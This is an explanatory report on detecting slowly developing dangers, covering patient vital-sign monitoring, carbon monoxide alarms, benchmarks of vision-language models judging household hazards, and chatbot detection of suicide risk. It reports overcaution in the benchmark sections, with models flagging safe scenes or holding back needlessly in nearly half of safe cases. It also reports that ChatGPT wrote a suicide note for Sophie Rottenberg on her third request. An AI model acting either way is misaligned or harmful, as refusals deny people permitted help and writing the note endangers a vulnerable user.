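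These trials are good evidence that continuous monitoring finds and shortens spells of low oxygen, but they don't show that it saves lives. The US trial was far too small to settle that, and its investigators say they can't be sure that half an hour less of low oxygen over two days matters to the patient. The expert panel in *Defining, Evaluating, and Managing Postoperative Respiratory Depression* similarly concluded that continuous monitoring improves detection, but found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care or length of stay.

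*Time to detection of serious adverse events by continuous vital sign monitoring* (Jensen, Eriksen and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide the strongest evidence on early warning. It studied 142 patients in Denmark who had a serious complication after abdominal surgery. The first severe deviation in their vital signs came a median of 42.8 hours before the complication, compared with 13 minutes for the first note of concern in their charts. But everyone in this comparison had a complication, so it can't show how often such deviations would be false alarms. A deviation two days beforehand may also have had nothing to do with the complication.

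*Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery* (Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that time spent below a fixed oxygen limit can work as a general warning of trouble. The study compared 277 patients who recovered without complications with 323 who had at least one within 30 days. The longest spell below 88% saturation had a median of 9 minutes in both groups. An alarm set to sound after about half an hour below 88% would sound for roughly a quarter of the patients in each group, or about 80 with complications and 70 without, which is no better than picking patients at random. To sound for only 5% of the patients without complications, the alarm would have to wait 115 minutes. Many of the complications probably had nothing to do with oxygen, so such an alarm might be better at predicting breathing problems in particular.

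### Adding up small deviations

Even a perfect continuous monitor could miss the decline of the man in the armchair if its software assessed each reading alone. Suppose his usual breathing rate is 14 breaths per minute and, as his infection spreads, six hourly readings are 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. An increase of one breath per minute could easily be chance, but six such increases in a row probably aren't.

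Factories have long used a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed the baseline:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − baseline − allowance)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the latest reading and S<sub>t</sub> is the running total. The allowance is the amount of deviation that the software ignores each time. The total can't fall below zero, so a week of slow breathing doesn't cancel the start of an illness. With a baseline of 14, an allowance of 1 and an alarm at 8, the six readings give:

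| Reading | Breaths per minute | Added to the total | Running total | NEWS2 points for breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 | 10 (alarm) | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth reading, when he is breathing 19 times a minute, a rate that still scores zero on NEWS2. The time this gains depends on the gap between readings. With hourly readings, the alarm comes four hours after the first reading. With readings every four hours, it comes after 16 hours, which removes much of the advantage.

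The false alarm rate depends on how much his breathing varies when he is well. If healthy readings are independent and scatter around 14 with a standard deviation of 2, this rule raises a false alarm about once every 340 readings, or 26 times a year with hourly readings. Raising the alarm threshold from 8 to 10 cuts false alarms to about nine a year, and in this example the alarm would still sound at the fifth reading. If he became seriously ill once a year and the system always caught it, about one alarm in ten would then be real.

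A hot night or a cold can raise many breathing readings in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent than the formula predicts. Their frequency also depends heavily on the scatter in the readings. With a standard deviation of 3 and the alarm at 8, a false alarm would come about every 42 readings, or less than two days.

A wrong baseline is worse. If his true average were 16 and the software assumed 14, it would raise an alarm about every eight readings while he was well. The software therefore has to estimate his baseline from a few weeks when somebody can confirm he was healthy. It also has to update that baseline slowly. If it averaged only the last two days, the baseline would shift along with a slow illness, and the alarm might never sound.

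A personal baseline also helps when the body compensates. A pulse of 108 is unremarkable in someone who has just had an accident, but a watch with a year of the cyclist's data would show that her resting pulse is usually 65. The software would still have to distinguish bleeding from fright, perhaps by checking whether her pulse settles after she has sat still for ten minutes.

### Counting exposure

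For some slow threats, a device can measure the cause instead of waiting for signs of harm. Carbon monoxide is the best example. It binds to the blood in place of oxygen, and the damage depends on both the concentration in the air and how long somebody breathes it. UL 2034, the US standard for home alarms, therefore sets a time window for each concentration. BRK's *What Levels of CO Cause an Alarm?*, a manufacturer's guide, gives these limits:

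| Carbon monoxide in the air | Alarm must not sound before | Alarm must sound by |
|---|---|---|
| 70 parts per million | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 150 parts per million | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 400 parts per million | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |

The limits correspond to about 10% of the blood's hemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide. They do not follow a simple sum of concentration times minutes, which would be 16,800 for the latest permitted alarm at 70 parts per million but only 6,000 at 400. This makes sense because the body clears the gas while taking it in. A rough model is:

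new blood level = old level + a × concentration − c × old level

The constants a and c are the rates of uptake and clearance. If the concentration in the air is constant, the blood level stops rising once clearance matches uptake. At 70 parts per million it levels off near 10% after many hours, and at 30 it does so at around 5%. This rule subtracts more as the total grows, unlike CUSUM, which subtracts the same allowance at every reading. A low exposure can therefore continue indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

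The minimum times reduce false alarms. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, says that lighting a gas stove will not set off a certified alarm. Since October 1998, alarms have also had to stay silent through 30 days at 30 parts per million, according to *UL 2034 Short History* (2005). A family with a slightly faulty boiler could breathe that much for a month, and blame their headaches on a virus, without the alarm sounding. This is probably a reasonable tradeoff for most households, since people tend to unplug an alarm that keeps sounding for no visible reason. It is worse for pregnant women and people with heart disease, because lower levels can harm them.

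A child in a hot car is a similar case, but the danger develops faster. A closed car in the sun can warm by about 10 °C in ten minutes, and a small child heats up much faster than an adult. A sleeping child also looks much like one who is losing consciousness from the heat. Because the heat builds so predictably, it is better to respond as soon as the car is locked with a child and no adult inside than to copy the carbon monoxide rule and add up the minutes the cabin spends above some temperature.

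The simplest systems for detecting a child left in a hot car only track the doors. If somebody opened a rear door before the drive, the car chimes when the engine stops. Loading groceries onto the back seat triggers the same chime, and since around 40 children a year die of heat in cars in the United States, nearly every chime is false. Drivers can tolerate the false alarms because looking over a shoulder takes a second, though they may stop noticing the chime. Newer systems use radar to detect the small movements of a child's breathing. Groceries don't trigger these, but the radar can't distinguish a forgotten child from one whose father is standing beside the car paying for fuel.

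Exposure rules work well for carbon monoxide and heat because scientists know roughly how much of each a body can take. Most illnesses have no comparable dose, and a camera can't measure, for example, how many bacteria are in a person's blood.

### Somebody who is worried

Relatives also know a person's baseline, often from decades of contact, including things no wristband measures. A daughter may notice that her father has stopped making jokes. Nurses pick up similar changes, and the CONCERN trial tested a warning score that infers their worry from how often they make entries in their patients' charts.

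In England, Martha's Rule makes such worry a formal trigger. It is named after Martha Mills, a girl who died in 2021 after a bicycle accident (Gregory, 2026, *Martha’s rule to be expanded to every A&E in England*). A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner, according to *Martha's Rule rolled out at every A&E department in England*, Goodlede's summary of BBC reporting. The rule already covers every inpatient ward, where callers ring a dedicated number, and was extended to maternity settings in June (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*). *Martha’s Rule to Expand Across England’s A&Es* (Adamou, 2026) reports that every emergency department will have it by March 2028.

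The number of calls from anxious families looks manageable so far. Goodlede reports that in an eight-month trial at seven hospital trusts, 69 calls led to urgent reviews, or little more than one per trust per month. Good News For The UK's *Martha’s Rule to be expanded to every A&E department in England* (2026) puts the national total at over 10,000 calls and credits the scheme with potentially saving hundreds of lives. If "hundreds" means 300, that is about one life for every 33 calls. This estimate is very loose, because nobody knows how many of those patients the staff would have rescued anyway. But a review takes a clinician one short visit, and saving one life for every 33 calls would easily justify that.

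If the daughter thinks her father doesn't seem himself, she could press a button that lowers the home system's CUSUM alarm threshold from 10 to 5 for the rest of the day. Doing this on ten days a year when he was well would add about three false alarms a year, and in the worked example the alarm would sound only one reading earlier. It would probably be more useful for her concern alone to prompt a call from a nurse or doctor.

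Relying on someone's worry to catch an emergency works only if that person is in touch with the patient and trusts their own judgment. A patient who speaks to nobody for weeks has no one to call for help. Many of the sepsis survivors and relatives in Lazzarino and colleagues' interviews had blamed the symptoms on tiredness or a cold. A relative who consults a chatbot first may lose more time, since chatbots sometimes underestimate the urgency of medical emergencies.

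### Slow threats that stay hidden

Some slow dangers, such as low levels of carbon monoxide, go undetected even with all of these remedies. Carbon monoxide also affects the whole household, so the people who would normally notice that a father is confused may have the same headache and poor concentration as he does.

Some emergencies develop over many months. If an old man gradually eats less, his pulse and breathing may stay normal until he is very weak. A baseline that updates slowly enough to catch sepsis will still adjust to a change that takes half a year, and a relative who visits every day may get used to it too. Weighing him monthly would catch the decline with few false alarms, but only if somebody had thought to include a scale in the system.

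An overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is harder to catch. A person who has swallowed enough to destroy their liver may feel fairly well for the first day, with normal breathing, pulse and temperature. The antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose. During that time a wristband would have no abnormal readings to add up and a visitor might see nothing wrong, so rescue depends on a blood test or on someone learning about the tablets.

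## Recognizing danger in what a camera or robot sees

A camera might reveal a recent overdose, which a wristband can't detect, by showing the empty packets on the table. Cameras can also pick up smoke, blood, a child on a window ledge, or a robot's own arm carrying a knife toward somebody. Getting from the image to a decision is the hard part. Developers used to build a detector for each kind of object and write a rule for each danger. Many are now trying vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, because a single model can handle questions about almost any scene.

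### Asking a model about danger

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, a projector puts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with a written question. It then gives every possible next word a probability. If the question allows only the answers HAZARD and SAFE, developers can turn the two probabilities into a score:

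S = ln [P(HAZARD) ÷ P(SAFE)]

The model outputs HAZARD if the score S is above zero. A score of 0.7 means HAZARD is about twice as likely as SAFE. Developers can move the threshold away from zero, as they can with any learned detector.

The developers of hospital models had to label past cases first. A designer can ask a general-purpose model whether a scene is dangerous without doing that, but then "dangerous" means whatever the model learned in training. It might cover every sharp knife or only a person who is bleeding. A designer who wants the word to mean that serious harm is likely and that help would reduce it has to say so in the question.

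Hand-written rules can still do narrow jobs. Zhou (2026) explains in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* that older systems on construction sites find the worker and the machine, estimate the distance between them and compare it with a fixed limit. Somebody has to design each rule, train each detector on labeled site photographs and adjust each limit to the camera's position, which is manageable for one type of machine on one site.

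Homes contain far more kinds of danger, most of them rare. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) call these the "long tail" of risks, which routine precautions such as smoke alarms don't cover. They drew on a US database that gathers about 500,000 injury reports a year from around 100 hospital emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A designer could write a rule about children and pills, but the next report would need another rule. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, and knowing the pair is rarely enough to tell whether someone is in danger. For example, a knife beside a person is harmless on a chopping board but dangerous in a robot's hand with the blade pointing at them.

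### Scenes that only look like emergencies

A general-purpose model may raise an alarm at anything that resembles an emergency. People make this mistake too. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on screens. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tests models for this problem with VERI, 100 pairs of images. Each pair shows an emergency and a similar-looking but harmless scene, such as a person who needs CPR and a class practicing on a mannequin. GPT-4o generated the images, and three people had them revised until all three agreed that one image in each pair clearly showed an emergency and the other was clearly safe.

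The researchers asked 17 models whether the situation in each image looked dangerous or safe. The models recognized 70–100% of the emergencies but called 31–96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 models are now old. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Emergencies caught, of 100 | Safe scenes called dangerous, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 55 |
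| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 66 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 80 | 31 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70 | 43 |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Choi and colleagues published. Their text gives false-alarm rates between 38% and 42% for the three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude), which are lower than those figures imply.

All 17 models got the same seven safe scenes wrong. These included a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen, a poster of a flood, and a person with ketchup on them. In these cases the models mostly misread the image. In the great majority of other errors, they identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk. One answer warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard. Four of the models did about as badly on 25 pairs of real photographs, though only one of those pairs showed a medical emergency.

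These false-alarm rates apply to look-alikes, which the researchers designed to be hard. Pictures of an empty kitchen should cause far fewer false alarms. But look-alikes occur regularly in homes, because people watch disaster films and spill ketchup. At GPT-4o's rate, one look-alike a day would cause about 200 false alarms a year.

Choi and colleagues also tested four models with a stricter prompt, which told them to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk requiring action. All four raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies, much as they would have with a higher threshold. A better threshold couldn't have fixed these models either, because the three whose probabilities the researchers examined had AUROCs between about 0.50, which is chance, and 0.73.

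### Judging when to step in

Tests on single images can't measure whether a model would react in time. For ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from September 2025, Jindal and colleagues used AI models to turn the emergency-room reports into written scenarios and short videos. The final set has 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds. In 94 of them somebody faces a realistic risk of injury, and the other 193 are safe but potentially confusing. Five people watched each clip and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, and the models being tested had to name the same moment.

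Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the moment to intervene by an average of 0.75 seconds, and came within half a second in 56% of the clips. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a half-second error can mean failing to catch a falling child. The models recognized risks much better in text than on video. Given text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude and 40% lower for GPT-5. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

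Warnings can also come too early. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 videos in which a household robot does something unsafe. Annotators marked when the robot's movement first visibly headed toward danger, when harm became unavoidable, and when it occurred. The best time for a warning was after the first moment and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94% of the videos as hazardous, but its warning came before any sign of danger was visible in 67% of the videos and at the best time in only 15%. GPT-5.1 flagged 75%, with 38% too early and 14% at the best time. Every video contains a hazard, so a program that sounded an alarm at the start of each one would have a perfect detection rate. For the same reason, we can't tell from the early warnings how often these models would raise an alarm when nothing was going to happen.

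Speed is also a problem, because larger models take longer to answer. Pu and colleagues built HD-Guard, in which a small model sorts each frame into green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot immediately, and yellow sends the last few frames to a larger model. The average delay was 3.1 seconds, half that of a single larger model in their comparison. Many household accidents unfold within about a second, so the system still depends on warning early. A three-second delay makes no difference for a man developing sepsis, so a designer could use the slowest and most accurate model available in that case.

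### What the best models did in late 2026

More recent evidence comes from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026. It tests the choices a robot makes during its own task. The model receives an instruction, such as to hand somebody a tool, along with either one image or a sequence of two to eight frames. It must then choose a response:

- proceed
- refuse, because the goal is harmful
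- ask for missing information
- proceed with specific precautions
- recover from a failed attempt (sequences only)
- call for a human (sequences only)

The table gives two kinds of error. A model "wrongly proceeded" if it simply carried on when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called somebody. It was "needlessly cautious" if it did anything other than proceed when proceeding was safe.

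| Model | Wrongly proceeded, single images | Needlessly cautious, single images | Wrongly proceeded, sequences | Needlessly cautious, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 51.1% | 26.1% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 performed best overall. It rarely ignored a danger, but it held back in about half of the single-image cases where it could safely have gone ahead. On sequences, RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model made for robots, carried on in almost nine out of ten cases that needed caution. The leading models still err mostly toward caution, but it is hard to say how much they have improved since VERI because results from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

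Needless caution in this benchmark is also less serious than a false alarm on VERI. For example, a robot might ask an unnecessary question or carry a cup more slowly than it needs to, which would annoy the owner but would not lead anyone to send an ambulance.

Cui and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did all three in 56.1% of the single-image cases and 61.5% of the sequences. Even when it correctly chose to proceed with precautions and identified the risk, its handling of the situation was inadequate about a fifth of the time.

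Training a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 purpose-made examples cut the rate at which it wrongly proceeded on single images from 64.7% to 7.0%, while needless caution rose from 1.9% to 17.4%. That is a much better trade-off than Claude's, though Qwen had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of task. On sequences, the trained model never wrongly proceeded but was needlessly cautious in 71.9% of the safe cases.

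None of this shows whether a robot would rescue a bystander. The instruction helps the model a lot by specifying which objects matter and what is about to happen. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a fully correct answer in 50.3% of the single-image cases, and in 32.3% when the researchers withheld the image. A system watching a man in an armchair through a camera has no such instruction. The closest thing to a rescue in the benchmark is a sequence in which the robot's task has gone wrong and a human must take over. Claude Opus 5.5 called for a human in about 91% of these cases, but also in 22% of the cases that the robot could have fixed itself.

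### Mistaking the unusual for the dangerous

Models probably raise some false alarms because they mistake odd scenes for dangerous ones. A scene can be odd without being dangerous, as with the man asleep on his kitchen floor in a heatwave. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) built a set of 610 images to separate the two properties. They called a scene hazardous if normal interaction with something in it could cause immediate harm, and anomalous if something in it clearly violated expectations for that place.

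| | Nothing unusual | Something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 213 images | 113 images |
| Hazard | 111 images | 173 images |

Researchers asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to judge hazard and anomaly separately. Without worked examples, the models found 89–95% of the hazardous images, but only 60–77% of the images they called hazardous were hazardous. Showing the models one example of each class helped. With those examples, Gemini 3 Flash found 88% of the hazards, and 82% of its hazard labels were correct. It made the fewest errors overall, yet about 23% of its labels were wrong.

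Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake anomalies for hazards. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers don't report how many of the 113 odd but harmless images each model called hazardous. Some of the false alarms could have come from ordinary scenes.

A second test offers some indirect support. The researchers ran their four-class prompt on the VERI images, counting "anomalous" as safe, and it was significantly more accurate on average than VERI's own question. Perhaps a model is less likely to label an odd scene dangerous when it can label it anomalous instead. But the new prompt also defined a hazard, which VERI's question didn't, and the definition alone might explain the gain. A designer can easily use both the extra class and the definition. The benefit may depend on the prompt's details, though, since adding worked examples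 made the results on VERI worse.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the bias begins in training. Fire and floods in training images usually come with real threats, and developers may penalize a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm. If models do judge danger by how unusual a scene looks, they would also miss some real dangers, because some dangerous scenes look entirely normal.

### A distant worker and an excavator

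Zhou's study of construction sites examines a different cause by looking inside the models. Excavators can kill workers who stand too close, so the danger depends on distance. Zhou digitally removed the workers from real site photographs, then made two versions of each, with the same worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. After manual checks, 355 pairs remained. Zhou asked two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the worker was close enough to be in danger.

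Qwen classified 74% of the distant workers as endangered, and InternVL classified all of them as endangered. Distance made little difference, since Qwen still raised a false alarm in 66% of the quarter of images where workers were farthest away, at 3.5 to 20 machine-widths.

Zhou splits the hazard score into parts:

S = b + Δ × r + ε

Here r is 0 for a distant worker and 1 for a close one. b is the average score with a distant worker, Δ is the amount added by moving the worker close, and ε is the variation between images. The model answers SAFE for a distant worker only if b + ε is below zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, so ordinary variation between images could not bring the score down to zero.

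The photographs with no worker show where b comes from.

| Scene | Average score, Qwen | Average score, InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Excavator, no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Same scene, distant worker | 0.69 | 8.03 |
| Same scene, close worker | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into the danger zone did. For InternVL the ratio was 3.2. The models were responding mainly to a worker and an excavator being in the same picture. For InternVL, an excavator and a question about excavator accidents were enough, even without a worker.

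The models' internal numbers contained information about distance, but it had too little influence on their answers. Zhou trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as its input, to tell close workers from distant ones. On scenes it hadn't seen, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, while the models' own answers reached only 0.68 and 0.63.

Zhou then tried to repair the fault. Removing individual components of the models didn't help, but a more selective method did, at least for Qwen. In this method, whenever the probe indicated that the worker was far away, the software shifted the model's internal state in a direction that lowers the hazard score. The table gives the results per 100 images. The unmodified model's rate is slightly above 74% because this test used smaller images.

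| Version of Qwen | Close workers flagged, of 100 | Distant workers wrongly flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86 | 78 |
| Higher threshold only | 78 | 64 |
| Repaired using the probe | 78 | 42 |

At the same sensitivity, the repair raised specificity from 0.36 to 0.58. This is an improvement over moving the threshold, but 42 false alarms per 100 distant workers would still be far too many on a busy site. The same repair changed none of InternVL's answers, because that model's scores started so high.

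The probe failed on unedited photographs, which is a bigger limitation. Zhou tested 70 real scenes with a worker inside the excavator's operating radius and 70 with workers safely outside it. The probe's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Qwen flagged 65 of the dangerous scenes and 62 of the safe ones. The claim that the models encode distance but underuse it is therefore well supported only for the edited images. In real scenes with several workers and awkward camera angles, the models may not encode distance reliably.

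A designer could measure distance separately, for instance with a depth camera, instead of relying on the model's estimate, and use the measurement to check the model's alarms. Zhou recommends something similar. Measuring distance would help with dangers that depend on it, but not with smoke or a man who has stopped breathing.

Developers of a kitchen monitor could also easily run this experiment to test whether it reacts to a child and a stove regardless of where the child is. They could photograph the same kitchen with no child, with a child at the far door, and with a child reaching for a pan. If most of the increase in the score comes between the first and second pictures, the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the family cooks together.

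### What the camera doesn't know about the person

Two people in identical pictures may need different help if, for example, one has a severe allergy or cannot walk without assistance. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine such facts with what they see. Each model received an image and a request, and could consult a store of reference pictures and facts about particular people, pets and belongings. The store also held look-alikes with different facts, so the model had to identify the right person.

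The hardest part of the benchmark has 140 cases that combine a visible hazard with a relevant personal fact. To succeed, a response has to deal with the hazard adequately, avoid seriously harmful advice, and use the fact about the right person.

| Model | Had to decide whether to consult the store | Received the stored facts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.9% | 76.4% |
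| GPT-6 Luna | 5.0% | 61.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol responded adequately to 98% of the acute hazards in the main test, where personal facts didn't count toward that score. Much of its trouble in the harder cases came from not looking those facts up. A home system could easily address this by including the resident's main medical facts with every image, but the model may then bring them into answers where they don't belong.

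The figures deserve some caution because GPT-6 Luna graded the answers, including its own, although Oh and colleagues had a second model check the scores on the hardest cases. The scenes were also edited images from a few locations, the people's histories were fictional, and no independent clinicians checked the recommended actions. But volunteers agreed that the personal fact changed the right response in 52 of the 56 cases they reviewed.

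Personal facts can also change whether a scene counts as danger. An image of a 78-year-old man asleep at three in the afternoon is weak evidence of danger. If the system also has a record that he started treatment for a urine infection yesterday, sepsis becomes much more likely, and it would be reasonable to wake him and ask how he feels.

### Hours in the same chair

None of these seven studies tests danger that builds over hours. Four use single images. The EmbodiSafety sequences have at most eight frames, the models in HomeSafe-Bench analyzed two seconds of video at a time, and the ASIMOV-2.0 clips last no more than 10 seconds. Jindal and colleagues also discarded clips if viewers' estimates of the last moment to intervene had a standard deviation of one second or more. A video of the man in the armchair would have failed this check, because nobody could mark that moment for sepsis to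 the nearest second.

Longer recordings would help only if the system kept track of what it had seen. HD-Guard missed one hazard because its larger model used only the last two frames, and the crucial clue appeared earlier.

A home system could instead use the vision-language model as a sensor and leave the judgment about danger to a separate rule. Every ten minutes, the software could use the model to check whether the man is in his chair, whether his eyes are open and whether there is a fresh drink beside him, which would give 144 sets of results a day. Suppose he normally gets up about eight times between breakfast and supper, and today he has got up twice. No single picture would look alarming, but a running total like the one for his breathing rate could detect the change.

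Models can get even simple factual questions wrong. Zhou asked Qwen whether a worker was visible in images that all contained one, and it said yes for only 62% of them. Many of the pasted workers were small, and a man in an armchair a few meters from the camera should be easier to see. Occasional random errors would also matter less in a total built from dozens of answers, but a consistent error, such as always mistaking his reading glasses for closed eyes, would be worse.

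The rule would need to trigger a mild response, because a healthy person may also spend all day in a chair reading. It would also need months of testing with people who sometimes fall ill, to measure how many false alarms it raises for each illness it catches.

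## Recognizing danger in conversation

A chatbot usually has only the words that a person types or speaks, and that person decides what to include. It can't count the person's breaths or see whether they have left their chair. Someone planning suicide may hide it or mention it as a joke. A man with sepsis may write that he is a bit tired because he doesn't know that anything else is wrong. If he then stops replying, the chatbot can't tell whether he has lost consciousness or gone to make dinner.

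A chatbot has some advantages over a camera or a wristband in recognizing danger. People sometimes type things they have told nobody else, and the chatbot can ask a question when something is unclear. How much this helps depends on the kind of danger.

| Danger | What the writer usually knows | What makes it hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | That they are in danger, though they may hide it | Jokes, song lyrics and fiction use the same words |
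| Medical emergency | The symptoms, but often not what they mean | The message may leave out the symptom that matters |
| Threat to another person | The plan, which they have good reason to hide | Many people write threats they never carry out |

A designer needs separate triggers for suicide risk, medical emergencies and threats to other people. A chatbot can offer help directly to a user who is suicidal or has chest pain, but the target of a threat isn't in the conversation.

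### How many people write about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in any given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at over 1.35 million people a week, based on the company's count of about 900 million users.

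OpenAI's estimate is based on what people wrote, so it misses people in danger who hid their plans, and it may include novelists and people worried about a friend. It also doesn't measure how many were about to act. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 1,600 would die in an average week. Even if all of them had written about it explicitly that week, they would make up only about one in 870 of the people in OpenAI's estimate. Many of the others may badly need help, but an alarm that treated everyone in the estimate as about to die would nearly always be wrong.

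### Why suicide is so hard to predict

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to identify which patients will die by suicide. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* pooled 102 models, from clinicians' judgments to computer algorithms. The models had a respectable AUROC of 0.79 and a specificity of 84%. But their sensitivity was 44%, so they missed more than half of the suicides, and their positive predictive value was 2.8%, so about 35 of every 36 people they labeled high-risk did not die by suicide during the studies.

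Machine learning has improved on this only a little. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a later review, found that the algorithms still missed more than half of the people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide. Their positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 16–17% for self-harm.

The review explains these low values with the positive likelihood ratio, or LR+, which measures how much an alarm should raise the estimated risk:

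LR+ = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

odds after an alarm = odds before it × LR+

The algorithms had an LR+ of just under 10. The table shows the PPV of a model with an LR+ of exactly 10 at the review's three levels of risk. The base rates are those implied by the formula.

| Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|
| About 0.01% | 0.10% |
| About 2% | 17% |
| About 16% | 66% |

The same model is useful in a clinic for people who have recently harmed themselves but nearly useless in the general population. The world's annual suicide rate is roughly 0.01%, and for a chatbot that checks its users every week, the base rate per check is about 50 times lower.

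Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* tested one model on the records of 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behavior.

| Specificity | Cases found, of 52 | False alarms | False alarms per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 95% | 12 | 375 | 31 |
| 90% | 19 | 751 | 40 |
| 80% | 33 | 1,502 | 46 |
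| 48% | 47 | 3,914 | 83 |

Even at the best ratio, 31 false alarms for each case found, the model missed more than three-quarters of the cases.

These results may be too pessimistic for chatbots. Models like this one use medical records to predict what a person will do much later, while a chatbot can use what somebody wrote a minute ago. That could be much stronger evidence, though none of these studies measured it. A chatbot also only has to find people whose risk is high enough and whom contact with another person would help, rather than predict who will die. If a false alarm means an unnecessary phone call from a friend, 31 false alarms for each person in crisis could be worthwhile.

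### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family found her conversations with ChatGPT, and NPR has read nearly 1,800 pages of them. She had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. Her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things had become.

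The user told ChatGPT directly about her suicidal thoughts, so detection was probably not the main problem. ChatGPT replied with a six-step plan that included seeing a professional, listing emergency contacts and calling 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever called. She later asked ChatGPT to write a suicide note, and it refused twice before writing one on her third request. Each request was strong evidence of danger, and the repetition made it stronger, but her family learned of the requests only after her death.

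Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have first asked about the suicidal thoughts, including when they had started that day and what had happened just before. Such questions are a form of care, and they also produce evidence that a classifier can't get if it only reads what a user volunteers.

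*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. But Reiley thinks that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached people who could have helped. Nobody can test that in a single case. If she is right, a chatbot that receives a confession and alerts nobody can be worse than no chatbot, because it takes the place of a friend who would have acted. Experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since then.

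### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious suicide risk.
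3. If it flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start talking to that person.
4. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in, but it includes nothing the user wrote.

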